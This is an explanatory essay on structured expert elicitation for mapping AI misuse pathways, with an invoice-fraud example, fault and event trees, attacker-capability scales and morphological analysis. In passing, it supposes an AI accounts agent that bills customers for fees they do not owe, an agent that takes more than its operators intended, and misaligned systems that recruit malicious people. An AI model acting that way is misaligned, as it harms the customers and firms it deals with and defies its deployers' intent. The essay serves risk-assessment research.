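# Mapping how AI could be misused: structured expert elicitation of attack pathways

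## What a misuse pathway is and why experts are asked to map it

Threat modelling means working out who or what could cause a given harm, how, and under what conditions. Security engineers do it for computer networks, and engineers in nuclear power and aviation use related methods to study accidents. In recent years, researchers and AI developers have applied it to AI, chiefly to study misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Some misuse is ordinary crime, such as fraud, but some would be rare and very large, such as an AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon. Regulators want developers to assess the larger dangers before anything happens. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods for such assessments without defining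 them.

Authors disagree about whether threat modelling requires an adversary. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat it as the branch of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary who intends harm, but note that some other authorities include threats without one. The broader definition suits AI better, because an AI system can also do damage that no person intended.

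A threat modeller's main product is a set of misuse pathways. A misuse pathway is a linked sequence of stages from an actor, or another starting condition, to a harm. Experts judge each stage separately. The actor's motivation is why it would want to cause harm or accept it, and its objective is the result it is trying to bring about. The target is the person, organisation or system acted upon. The means are the skills, tools, access and resources the actor uses. Other stages are events, such as a safeguard failing. Touzet and colleagues call a pathway a risk scenario. They want it to include the first event, the conditions that must already hold, the later events in causal order, the points where a safeguard may hold or fail, and the harm at the end, so "AI helps criminals steal money" would not qualify.

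### An invoice fraud, stage by stage

Suppose a criminal group's motivation is money. That motivation could also lead it to steal cars or sell drugs, but its objective is more specific, which is to trick businesses into paying it. Its targets are small firms. Its means are an AI model that writes invoices and messages, along with things that text can't provide, such as a bank account to receive the payments.

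The crime is common even without AI. The Irish Times, in *Businesses lost almost €20m to online fraud over last two years* (2026), reported figures from a fraud-awareness campaign by Ireland's banking federation. Firms that fell victim lost €22,000 on average, and scammers had targeted 67 per cent of small and medium-sized firms in the previous twelve months. Typically, a scammer posing as a known supplier sends new bank details, and the firm later pays a genuine invoice into the wrong account.

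Separating the stages lets an expert identify where a proposed pathway fails. Suppose the target is instead a large company where two people must approve any change to a supplier's bank details. Better-written messages may then help the group very little. Or suppose the motivation is to disrupt a town's public services. The means are still available, but an expert would question why the objective is to trick small firms into paying false invoices.

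### Why counting and testing are not enough

Even for invoice fraud, which leaves many records, the records do not isolate the part AI plays. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 24,768 complaints in 2025 of business email compromise, which is fraud through messages that seem to come from a known business contact. Losses came to $3.05 billion. Only 135 of those complaints (about 0.5%) mentioned AI, with losses of $30.3 million (about 1%). But analysts applied the AI label only where the person complaining had mentioned AI, the marketing-news site PPC Land reports, and a bookkeeper who has paid a false invoice rarely knows whether AI wrote it. The true share could be many times higher, but it cannot be estimated from this count.

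There is very little data on severe misuse. Jackson and colleagues observe that the catastrophes AI risk models are meant to anticipate have not happened, and that near misses are poorly documented. Getting better data would mean waiting for these catastrophes to occur. The baseline, meaning the estimated risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, is also getting harder to observe as AI becomes part of attackers' everyday work.

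Developers can test a model directly, and might find that it writes invoices a bookkeeper cannot tell from real ones. Such a test would not show whether a criminal group would adopt the model, which firms the group would target or how much it would gain. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. According to the paper, a benchmark covers the first task and part of the second. Whether attackers adopt a tool also depends on how much money it saves them, how far it lets them scale up, how little skill it demands and whether it gets past existing defences.

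Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract information or money. Language models could write fluent phishing emails by late 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in 2023, and an industry group's count of attacks fell sharply after a provider of free web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited attacks, though they allow that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology. They also cite the researcher Cormac Herley, who argues that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most trusting people reply, in which case a test of fluent writing would measure the wrong skill.

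The flat trend did not last, at least among older people. The FBI counted 2,856 phishing and spoofing complaints from people aged 60 and over in 2023 and 48,064 in 2025. AI may have caused some of that rise, or people may have changed what they report and how. Someone who knows how fraud gangs work can judge between these explanations better than someone who has only the benchmark scores.

Tests that involve people have a related weakness. An uplift trial, for example, compares people who have access to a model with people who do not, so its result depends on whom the researchers recruit. A trial with novices is poor evidence of what a professional gang could do with the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that automated tests, attacks staged by hired experts and uplift trials all build in assumptions about the attacker, and that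 evaluators could state those assumptions much more precisely.

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting, discussing and combining expert judgements. In its best-known form, the Delphi method, experts answer in rounds and revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the core principles as repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. Anonymity matters because people tend to defer to the most senior or most confident member, and the panel's answers then repeat that person's opinion.

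It is unclear how much experts know that the tests and records leave out. In a small check, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, asked a cybersecurity specialist to review twelve probability estimates, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning attached. He objected to all three, but he was a single reviewer in a field with many past attacks to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about how well experts would do on biological weapons. Jackson and colleagues are warier. They write that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no data to calibrate on, and that elicitation is partly a way of making up for tests that fail to capture real conditions. Few people, moreover, know both AI and the relevant field of harm.

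### Finding pathways and estimating them

Elicitation covers two jobs, which Touzet and colleagues call scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building means finding the pathways, either through open discussion or through a more systematic method such as morphological analysis, which lists the possible values of each stage and checks every combination for consistency. Risk estimation means estimating how likely each pathway is and how much harm it would do. Touzet and colleagues criticize most existing work on AI for doing the two separately, which they say leads researchers to quantify whatever is easy to measure.

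For *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), law enforcement specialists and policy officials reviewed a draft map of the points where AI could help an offender. They also checked that the scenarios covered a range of attacks and victims, and suggested constraints for each type of offender. An investigator can do all of this from experience, without estimating any probabilities.

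*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consists almost entirely of estimation. Its organisers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and took the risks from an existing list with 24 subdivisions. For each risk, the experts estimated a probability distribution for the severity of harm over five years. Murray and colleagues asked narrower questions, each about a single stage. If a certain benchmark programming task is the hardest that a model can solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access to that model could develop a given type of malicious software? The task serves as a risk indicator, something measurable that the experts use to estimate a quantity in the risk model.

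Mapping pathways and estimating their probabilities are prone to different errors. If a panel overlooks a pathway, later calculations will leave it out too, and the total risk estimate will be too low. Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues suspected that many current methods give lower bounds on risk for this reason. A bad probability estimate is at least written down, so others can dispute it. The two tasks may also suit different people, since a detective who recognises every trick criminals use may be very poor at judging whether something will happen one time in ten or one time in fifty.

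### Fault trees and event trees

Safety engineers use two standard diagrams, the fault tree and the event tree, to show how a harm comes about. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use them on a large scale. Its analysts broke a reactor accident down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the results.

To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts from the harm and works back to its causes. For example, the harm at the top might be "a small firm pays a criminal's account". For this to happen, false bank details must get into the firm's payment records and go undetected until the money leaves. The analyst joins these two conditions with an AND gate because both are necessary. The false details can come from a supplier's hacked mailbox or from an imitation of the supplier's mailbox, so the analyst joins those sources with an OR gate. The analyst can then read off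 the smallest combinations of events that are enough to produce the harm, which engineers call minimal cut sets. This tree has two, one for each source of the false details. Both require the details to go undetected, so checking them is the obvious defence.

An event tree starts from a first event and runs forward, branching wherever a safeguard may work or fail. Say that criminals send 1,000 messages with false bank details. If mail filters stop 700, then 300 reach a bookkeeper. In the figures that The Irish Times reported, 80 per cent of businesses that had received unexpected or urgent requests said they took steps to verify them, so let a fifth of the 300, or 60, go unchecked. If banks block half of those payments, 30 frauds succeed. As a product:

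1,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 30

The filter and bank figures are invented, and the 80 per cent is self-reported by firms. The layout is still useful because an expert can take each branch in turn and ask what AI would change. If AI-written text got 600 messages past the filters instead of 300, and nothing else changed, successful frauds would double to 60. That doubling is uplift, the increase due to AI in an attacker's chance of success, number of attempts or damage. But phoning the supplier on the number on file works equally well however fluent the message is.

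Multiplying these probabilities treats the two failures as independent, but a firm with a poor mail filter is probably also one that skips the phone call. More than a fifth of the firms whose filters failed may therefore pay without checking, which would make 30 too low. Most current AI risk models also assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

### Who is acting: three cases

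In the invoice fraud described so far, the group makes the decisions and uses AI as a tool for parts of the work.

The same group could instead delegate the attack to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with little supervision. The group tells the agent to obtain payments, and the agent picks the firms, writes to them and answers their queries. The group still supplies the motivation, but the agent, rather than a person, may choose the target and the means.

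In the "AI as actor" case, an AI system takes harmful steps that no person intended. For example, an honest company might tell its AI accounts agent to collect overdue payments as fast as possible, and the agent might bill customers for fees they do not owe. The customers would lose money much as they would to a fraudster, but an investigator would find no person who meant to defraud them.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sorts harms in a similar way, largely by who has bad intent. Its misuse category, in which the user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, covers both attacks that use the AI as a tool and attacks delegated to it. The paper divides unintended harm into misalignment, where the AI system knowingly (in a very broad sense) causes harm against the developer's intent, and mistakes, where the system does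 not know that its outputs will lead to harm. The false fees could be either, depending on whether the agent knew that the customers owed nothing. A fourth category, structural risks, covers harms from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the damage.

Shah and colleagues expect many real scenarios to be mixtures, such as a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it. Invoice fraud can also mix the cases. A gang might tell its agent to collect small sums that nobody will notice, and the agent might take enough to bankrupt a firm, which the gang did not intend.

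## Choosing the stages

The four stages of the invoice fraud (motivation, objective, target and means) are a common composite of several schemes. Other researchers divide pathways differently. The choice of stages matters because experts answer only the questions they are asked. If no stage covers motivation, a panel can accept a pathway without explaining why a gang would attempt it.

### Published schemes

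A Norwegian working group advising the Chief of Defence divided security threats into actor, goal, method and means (Johansen 2018, *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*). The same four parameters appear in a later revision, *Scenario classes for force structure planning*, from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI). The group's goals range from regime change, which is an objective, to economic gain, which is closer to a motivation. Merging the two may do little harm in defence planning, but a fraud panel could not tell from "economic gain" which crime to assess.

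The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) has a similar ambiguity. It lists 19 attacker objectives as the "why" behind attacks. One of them, "communication compromise", covers intercepting, altering or impersonating messages between an AI system and its users. Someone might do that to steal money or to spy on a rival, so the entry doesn't specify the attacker's underlying motive.

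*Risk Assessment for Scenarios* (Whitney and Thompson, 2009) separates motivation from objective. In its method for assessing terrorist threats, experts first describe each attack by who, what, when, where, why and how, with motivations under "why" and objectives and targets under "what". In the most detailed version, a panel then scores each attack separately on the group's motivation and intent, how well the target suits the group, and the group's capability, using a five-point scale from strongly inconsistent (very unlikely) to strongly consistent (likely).

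In their invented example, one group has the highest possible score for motivation, but the target suits it poorly and its capability score is neutral. A single overall score would hide these differences. Separate scores also help experts look for the right evidence, since a group's publications may show whom it wants to attack, while its attempts to obtain materials are evidence of what it can do.

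*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) is more general and describes six types of catastrophic risk along seven dimensions. Intent is whether anyone means to do harm. Competency is whether the harm comes from a model succeeding or failing at something. Entity is whether humans, AI systems or both cause it. Polarity is whether the harm comes from one agent or from several interacting. Linearity is whether it comes from a direct chain of causes or from feedback loops and cascades. Reach is whether it spills over onto third parties, and order is whether it is a direct effect or follows from an earlier effect.

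These dimensions are too broad to serve as stages. Chin gives cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons the same rating on every dimension but one of the seven, entity, which is human for attacks with these weapons and variable for cyberattacks. Some of the ratings are also debatable. Chin classes the harm from these weapons as mostly confined to those involved in the activity, though most victims of a biological attack would be bystanders. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. Chin also draws a separate pathway for each risk, from a hazard (usually something a model can do) through an event to its consequence.

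The dimensions are more useful for choosing safeguards. Chin suggests, for example, checking who a developer's customers are to guard against intentional harm, and analysing the causes of past AI failures to guard against unintentional harm. A scheme that leaves out intent does not prompt a panel to distinguish between the two.

### What happens when motivation has no stage

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) divide cyberattacks by actor, target and vector. Several of them, including Murray and Quarks, work at SaferAI, a research organisation. The vector is the sequence of events through which the actor harms the target, so it covers most of what other schemes call method and means. The team also considered the attacker's intent and the target's level of defence, but left both out as redundant because, in their view,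 the defence level follows from the target, and the intent follows from the actor and the vector. For example, a criminal group that encrypts a company's files and demands payment presumably wants money.

Using fewer stages considerably reduces the number of combinations. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of actor, target and vector in their cyber examples, and adding a stage with only four motives would raise that to 2,240.

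The inference works for ransomware but is less reliable for some other attacks on SaferAI's list. One of its nine scenarios is a denial-of-service attack, which floods an online service with traffic until customers cannot reach it. The attackers could be extorting the company, working for a competitor or protesting against something it did, and the same actor and vector fit all three. Murray and colleagues also reintroduce intent by grouping targets partly by what attackers want from them. For example, defence firms and government facilities fall under "espionage and state-interest targets".

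SaferAI's models include the effects of motivation in two numbers, the number of actors and the attempts each actor makes per year. An expert who expects AI to double the number of actors might mean that more people will be able to commit the crime, or that more people will want to because the money has become easier to make. Stopping AI models from helping novices would address the first problem, while recovering stolen payments quickly would do more about the second. With a separate motivation stage, the expert would have to say which they meant.

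### Profiling the attacker

All the schemes for deliberate attacks need a description of the attacker, but AI developers' descriptions are often vague. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* surveys the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic, an AI company, specified an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" without defining the terms, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker for either weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. If two developers measure uplift for different attackers, their results aren't comparable.

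SaferAI takes its actors from a scale by RAND, a US research organisation, which published five operational capacity levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND needed the levels to work out how well AI companies should protect their models from theft. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reuse the definitions:

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Existing infrastructure and access |
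|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure; no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access to the target; insiders have access but far fewer resources |
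| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The levels describe operations, so the same group can appear at more than one. For instance, a capable hacking group operates at OC2 when it goes after low-priority targets. Murray and colleagues therefore define an OC3 actor as one whose operations reach OC3 but no higher.

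RAND acknowledges that putting funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure on one scale is a simplification. OC3, the most mixed level, includes criminal hackers, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, because defending against any of them takes a comparable investment. That grouping is sensible for a company setting a security budget, but it is a poor basis for inferring intent because these actors want very different things.

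The 2026 taxonomy keeps such attributes separate. It has six, with 29 tiers between them:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Number of tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Writes prompts in existing interfaces | Achieves what the field thought impossible | 5 |
| Prior domain knowledge | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery | 5 |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | Institution with 100 or more members | 5 |
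| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities | 4 |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 5 |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | 5 |

A profile has one tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute, so it can describe an attacker who is strong in some attributes and weak in others. One of the taxonomy's two worked examples is a lone researcher with graduate training and months to spend, but little money and little experience of AI. On RAND's scale, this person's budget would suggest OC1 and their time would suggest OC3. Because the researcher already has the relevant knowledge, the taxonomy recommends testing whether a model helps with planning rather than whether it can supply facts.

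The taxonomy has five attributes with five tiers each and one with four, which gives 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 possible attacker profiles. No panel could go through them all, so the taxonomy is better suited to specifying a particular attacker than to listing every kind.

The evidence behind the tiers is uneven. The taxonomy's time-horizon tiers draw on 272 terrorism cases with usable planning times and on records of how long hackers stayed in a network before anyone noticed (a median of 14 days in 2025). The taxonomy includes the caveat that the terrorism data measure preparation, while the hacking data measure the attack itself. The tiers can also be hard to apply. In both worked examples, the written description of the attacker's skill with AI fits the tier below the one assigned in the profile.

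None of the six attributes covers motivation, because the taxonomy classifies attackers by their capacity to do harm. Criminals and activists with the same skills and budget should therefore have the same profile. But motive does affect the profile in the second worked example, a group of five criminals who want money. Their motive appears only in the accompanying text, which explains their short time horizon by their wish for quick returns.

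A more detailed profile does not always change a test result. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* found that the attacker's sophistication had little effect on how AI models responded. The type of fraud, the model used and whether the attacker split a request into smaller parts mattered much more. But a novice and a professional may get very different results from the same answer, and a test of the model's responses alone would miss that.

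### Tests of a good set of stages

Johansen takes a list of tests for stages from Maria Stenström, who also writes on morphological analysis. Stages should be meaningful, equally important, abstract, straightforward and independent of each other, and they should have many internal connections. Independence makes more sense here as a rule against repetition, meaning that an expert should not be able to work out the answer to one stage from the answers to the others. SaferAI dropped intent because it failed that test. Stages that pass can still be connected. A gang that wants money, for example, will look for targets that have it, so motivation and target can hardly be statistically independent. Such connections are useful because they let experts reject combinations that do not fit together.

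The values of a stage should cover every case and overlap as little as possible. Johansen recommends fixing the two extremes first and then filling in the middle. The Norwegian group's actors, for example, run from states to individuals, with networks and businesses in between. Overlap is hard to avoid. The group's methods include both criminality, meaning any violation of the law, and attacks on infrastructure or the population, so a terrorist bombing fits both. Its list of means covers every case only because it ends with "other means". Invoice fraud would presumably go there, along with most other crimes for profit, which leaves an expert with very little to judge.

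Stages must also be narrow enough for someone to estimate. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) shows how to split the estimate for one step of a cyberattack into the probability that the attackers have access to the necessary capabilities and the probability that they succeed if they do. If the first is 0.5 and the second is 0.4, the probability that they have access and succeed is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Different people might be best placed to estimate each probability, since the first depends on what criminals can get hold of and the second on technique.

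According to Murray and colleagues, narrow stages are easier to match with benchmarks, and they show which steps a safeguard should target. But the more finely analysts split a stage, the more they must specify particular routes, and they will miss some that an expert making a broader estimate might have allowed for. Experts may also picture different routes when they estimate different stages. For example, one might estimate the chance that a fraudulent invoice gets past the mail filter, imagining that it comes from a supplier's hacked mailbox, while another estimates the chance that the bookkeeper believes it, imagining a lookalike address. Multiplying their estimates would not give the chance that either fraud succeeds.

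SaferAI therefore stops splitting once an expert can estimate each step and the steps cover the different ways AI could help. It leaves out steps that help an attacker but are not necessary, and steps whose failure it has already counted. It also avoids splitting where there are data on the outcome as a whole. In the invoice fraud, for instance, a survey already gives the share of Irish businesses that say they verify unexpected requests. That figure is imperfect, but dividing verification into becoming suspicious, deciding to phone and finding the right number would mean guessing three probabilities instead.

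Experts also tire as the number of quantities grows. For each quantity in the model, SaferAI asks for a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a confidence level, and it repeats these questions for about five levels of AI capability. A pathway with ten quantities would require 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 numbers from every expert before any second round, and splitting each quantity in two would raise that to 400.

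The extra work may not produce better estimates. In an online exchange, a commenter asked whether experts would do as well if SaferAI showed them everything a model can do and asked for the annual risk. Krys, a SaferAI researcher, replied that the detailed questions had worked better in their experience, citing comments from experts at their workshops. Such comments are weak evidence about accuracy, and Krys treats it as a separate question whether the individual estimates can produce a reliable annual figure.

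### Starting from the actor or from the harm

A panel can also work through the stages in different orders. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* divides a cyberattack into six steps, starting with the existence of criminals who attempt it and ending with economic damage to a large company. This order suits a panel that knows the attackers well. Fraud investigators, for example, know what gangs want and can afford, so they can work forward from a gang to its likely victims, although they will miss attacks by actors they haven't thought of.

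Starting from the harm turns up other causes. If the harm is that a small firm pays the wrong account, the cause could be a criminal gang, a dishonest bookkeeper, a typing error, or an AI accounts agent that misread a document. Johansen describes a version of this approach for rare disasters, in which planners assume that the disaster has happened and work out what conditions must have been in place. The weakness is that the panel may list possible attacks that nobody has a reason to carry out, so it still has to ask about motivation afterwards.

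Chin usually starts from what an AI model can do. That is convenient for developers, who can test a model's capabilities more easily than they can study criminals, but it does not suit every risk. For environmental harm, Chin starts from data centres that use a lot of energy.

SaferAI mixes the approaches, selecting attacks by actor, target and vector, then working back from the harmful event to find the steps that had to succeed. Starting from the actor is probably quicker for a common crime with well-known offenders, but starting from the harm seems safer for rare and severe harms, which have few past attackers to learn from.

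### Invoice fraud under two schemes

Suppose AI can now write convincing invoices for almost nothing, and a panel wants to know how this affects the gang.

The closest of the nine scenarios in SaferAI's scheme has an OC1 actor who uses social engineering and business email compromise against financially attractive targets. The panel would first have to decide whether the gang belongs at OC1. Ten experienced professionals who plan for months are closer to OC3, and they may need less help with writing than an amateur. Next, the panel would divide the attack vector into steps, such as getting the message past the mail filter, convincing the bookkeeper and moving the money before the bank blocks the payment. The experts could then see that better writing helps with the first two steps and hardly at all with the third.

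They would have less reason to discuss why the gang commits this crime. If the gang used to steal cars, cheap invoices might lead it to switch to fraud, but that switch would appear only in the estimated number of actors, and only if an expert thought of it. A second group with the same skills and budget would look identical to the gang, even if its aim were to disrupt a town's public services.

The two groups would differ on motivation, one of Whitney and Thompson's three scores. The gang would score highly and the second group poorly, because tricking small firms does little to disrupt public services. Scoring target suitability also means asking which firms are worth the effort. A firm with only €500 to lose may not have been worth an hour of a fraudster's time, but it could be worth a message that costs nothing to send.

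The weakness of this scheme is its single score for capability. A gang that writes badly but controls plenty of bank accounts could get the same neutral score as one that writes well but has nowhere to receive the money, even though AI would remove only the first gang's main obstacle. To show that difference, the panel would have to break capability into steps, which means rebuilding much of SaferAI's vector. Repairing SaferAI's scheme is less work, since the panel only has to add one question about motivation to each attack on its list.

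## Generating pathways and discarding implausible ones

Once a panel has chosen its stages, it must list each stage's possible values and decide which combinations are worth studying. Experts who brainstorm will mostly name crimes they have already seen. Morphological analysis is slower, but it starts from every combination of the listed values, including those nobody would have proposed, and removes the ones with incompatible values.

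Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed the method in the 1930s and 1940s. He used it on subjects as different as jet propulsion and the legal aspects of space travel. Johansen describes five steps. The analyst states the problem as exactly as possible, then chooses the stages (Zwicky's "parameters") and lists the values of each. Next, the analyst puts the values in a table called a morphological box, which has one column per stage, so that one value from each column makes a combination. The analyst then discards the inconsistent combinations and selects the most useful of the rest.

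### Checking pairs instead of whole combinations

Throwing out combinations is the laborious part. Suppose a panel on invoice fraud lists five motivations, six objectives, eight targets and ten means. The number of combinations is the product of these numbers:

5 × 6 × 8 × 10 = 2,400

Reviewing every combination at a minute each would take the panel 40 hours. Ritchey (2004), in *Strategic Decision Support using Computerised Morphological Analysis*, describes a shortcut called cross-consistency assessment, in which experts compare values two at a time and ask whether both could be true of the same case. If not, the panel discards every combination that contains both. For example, the panel might decide that a group whose motivation is to disrupt a town's public services would not have the objective of tricking small firms into paying false invoices. Ruling out that pair removes 8 × 10 = 80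 combinations, one for each choice of target and means.

To count the pairs, the panel multiplies the numbers of values for every two stages and adds up the results. If stage i has n_i values, the total is the sum of n_i × n_j over all pairs of stages. Here that is:

(5 × 6) + (5 × 8) + (5 × 10) + (6 × 8) + (6 × 10) + (8 × 10) = 308

The work now takes about five hours. Adding a fifth stage with five values would raise the combinations to 12,000 but the pairs to only 453. Ritchey explains that combinations grow exponentially with the number of stages, while pairs grow roughly with the square of that number. Checking pairs instead of combinations is pointless in a very small table, since four stages with two values each produce 16 combinations and 24 pairs.

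Analysts can exclude some pairs because they are logically contradictory, such as an actor who works alone and a means that is a team of callers. They can exclude others because they are conceivable but very unlikely on the evidence, such as a beginner with $1,000 who controls a national telephone network. Ritchey also allows analysts to exclude pairs on normative grounds, but advises great care. Normative exclusion makes some sense for a government choosing among its own policies, but very little for a panel studying attackers, who may not share its norms.

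Ritchey, who worked at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, describes a study of terrorist threats for Sweden's nuclear power inspectorate. The table had more than a million combinations, and the pairwise check cut them to 2,154. No panel could discuss that many, but software lets a user fix some values and see which combinations remain. Specifying a single insider who wanted to stop operations left 24.

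The check also exposes vague definitions, because two experts must agree on what "criminality" and "other means" cover before they can agree on whether the two are compatible.

### The Norwegian defence study

Johansen's four stages have four actors, four goals, eight methods and six means, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 combinations and 176 pairs. After a small group of experts had judged the pairs, 12 combinations survived, or about 1.6% of the total. The group merged those that resembled each other into six classes:

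| Class | Survivors | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic attack | 1 | A state uses large-scale force to take part of the country and extract political concessions |
| Limited attack | 3 | A state seeks concessions with a smaller force, by taking territory, denying access to an area or attacking infrastructure or people |
| Coercive diplomacy | 2 | A state seeks concessions through a show of force or economic pressure |
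| Terrorist attack | 3 | A network or individuals attack infrastructure or people to win political concessions |
| Criminality | 2 | A business or individuals break the law for economic gain |
| Military peacetime operations | 1 | A state holds exercises or gathers intelligence |

No surviving combination includes a network or a state that seeks economic gain. An international fraud gang would therefore have to count as "individuals", and there is no place for a government short of money, which might tell its hackers to steal money. Those exclusions may be reasonable for army planning, but a panel on AI misuse using the table would have to reconsider them.

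The most important pair Johansen excluded was "state" and "military control over entire territory". He accepts that states in general can conquer countries, but he identified Russia as the only state that might try to conquer Norway and judged that it could not. Russia would need a very large build-up of forces, which would give Norway and NATO time to respond.

This judgement also ruled out the goal of regime change, because the group assumed that overthrowing the government required control of the whole territory. Regime change could combine with any of four actors, eight methods and six means, so ruling it out removed 4 × 8 × 6 = 192 combinations, a quarter of the field.

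That number overstates the effect in one way, because most of the 192 combinations would have failed anyway, such as the one in which an individual brings about regime change through economic sanctions. Judging by the rest of the table, reversing the decision about Russia would probably restore only one combination, a full invasion in which a state uses large-scale force to occupy the country and replace its government. However, a defence ministry would presumably want to consider that combination more than almost any other on the list.

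### Why the judgements need dates and reasons

The Norwegian group did its work for a 2007 defence review. Johansen's article, published a decade later, still describes full control as beyond Russia's capacity "today and in a foreseeable future". A panel that met after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 might well have reached the same conclusion, but it would have had to justify it again.

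Judgements about AI can go out of date quickly. In 2020, a panel could reasonably have ruled out a fraudster who speaks no English but sends thousands of fluent English messages. By late 2022, language models could write those messages. A panel should therefore record the date and reason for each pair it rejects, and what evidence would change its mind. Johansen and Ritchey both list this kind of audit trail as an advantage of the method, because outsiders can trace a missing scenario to the judgement that removed it.

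Johansen also recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst reverses a judgement and checks which combinations are restored. With 176 pairs, a computer can reverse each one in turn. To decide which judgements deserve more discussion, it would be better to look for reversals that restore a severe combination than to count the combinations restored. The invasion example shows that the count is a poor guide. Johansen also mentions the option of rating consistency on a five-point scale, which would let a panel mark a pair as doubtful without deleting every combination that contains it.

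The method treats unlikely events somewhat inconsistently. Johansen writes that a scenario belongs in the set because it might happen, whatever its probability. Yet the consistency check excludes combinations that rest on highly improbable assumptions, so experts make rough probability judgements before anyone asks them for an estimate. This matters little when the excluded cases are minor, but the check could also exclude the rare and very large harms that the panel was set up to find.

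The opposite error is also possible, because a combination can pass every pairwise check and still be impossible. Consider a combination of a fraudster who works alone, a target list of 1,000 firms, and a personal phone call to each firm on the same morning. Every pair is consistent, because one person can email 1,000 firms or personally phone a handful, and a large gang with a call centre could phone all 1,000. But one person cannot make all those calls in a morning. To catch this, a panel has to review each surviving combination as a whole. It should also record why a combination is impossible, because an AI system that can hold many phone conversations at once would make this one possible.

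A combination that survives all this is only consistent. The method gives no indication of how likely it is.

### How easily people miss a missing branch

Cross-consistency assessment can only test values that someone has listed, and Johansen concedes that his table may omit some scenarios. People are bad at spotting what is missing from a list, so asking experts to review it is an unreliable safeguard.

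*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports an experiment that used a tree diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details. One group of students saw a full tree with six main branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief. Two other groups saw trees with three of those branches removed. Every tree also had a branch for "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. The students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused.

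Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. Students who saw a tree without the first three of these should therefore have put all four shares under "other":

19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8%

They put 14.0% there. The researchers also ran the test with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

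| Participants | Branches removed | Number of people | Share given to "other" | Share expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches people could still see. Among students, for instance, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% when the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief were removed.

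Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh. With the same branches removed, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while the students moved about 16%. But the groups of mechanics were small, and even they left more than half of the missing share unaccounted for.

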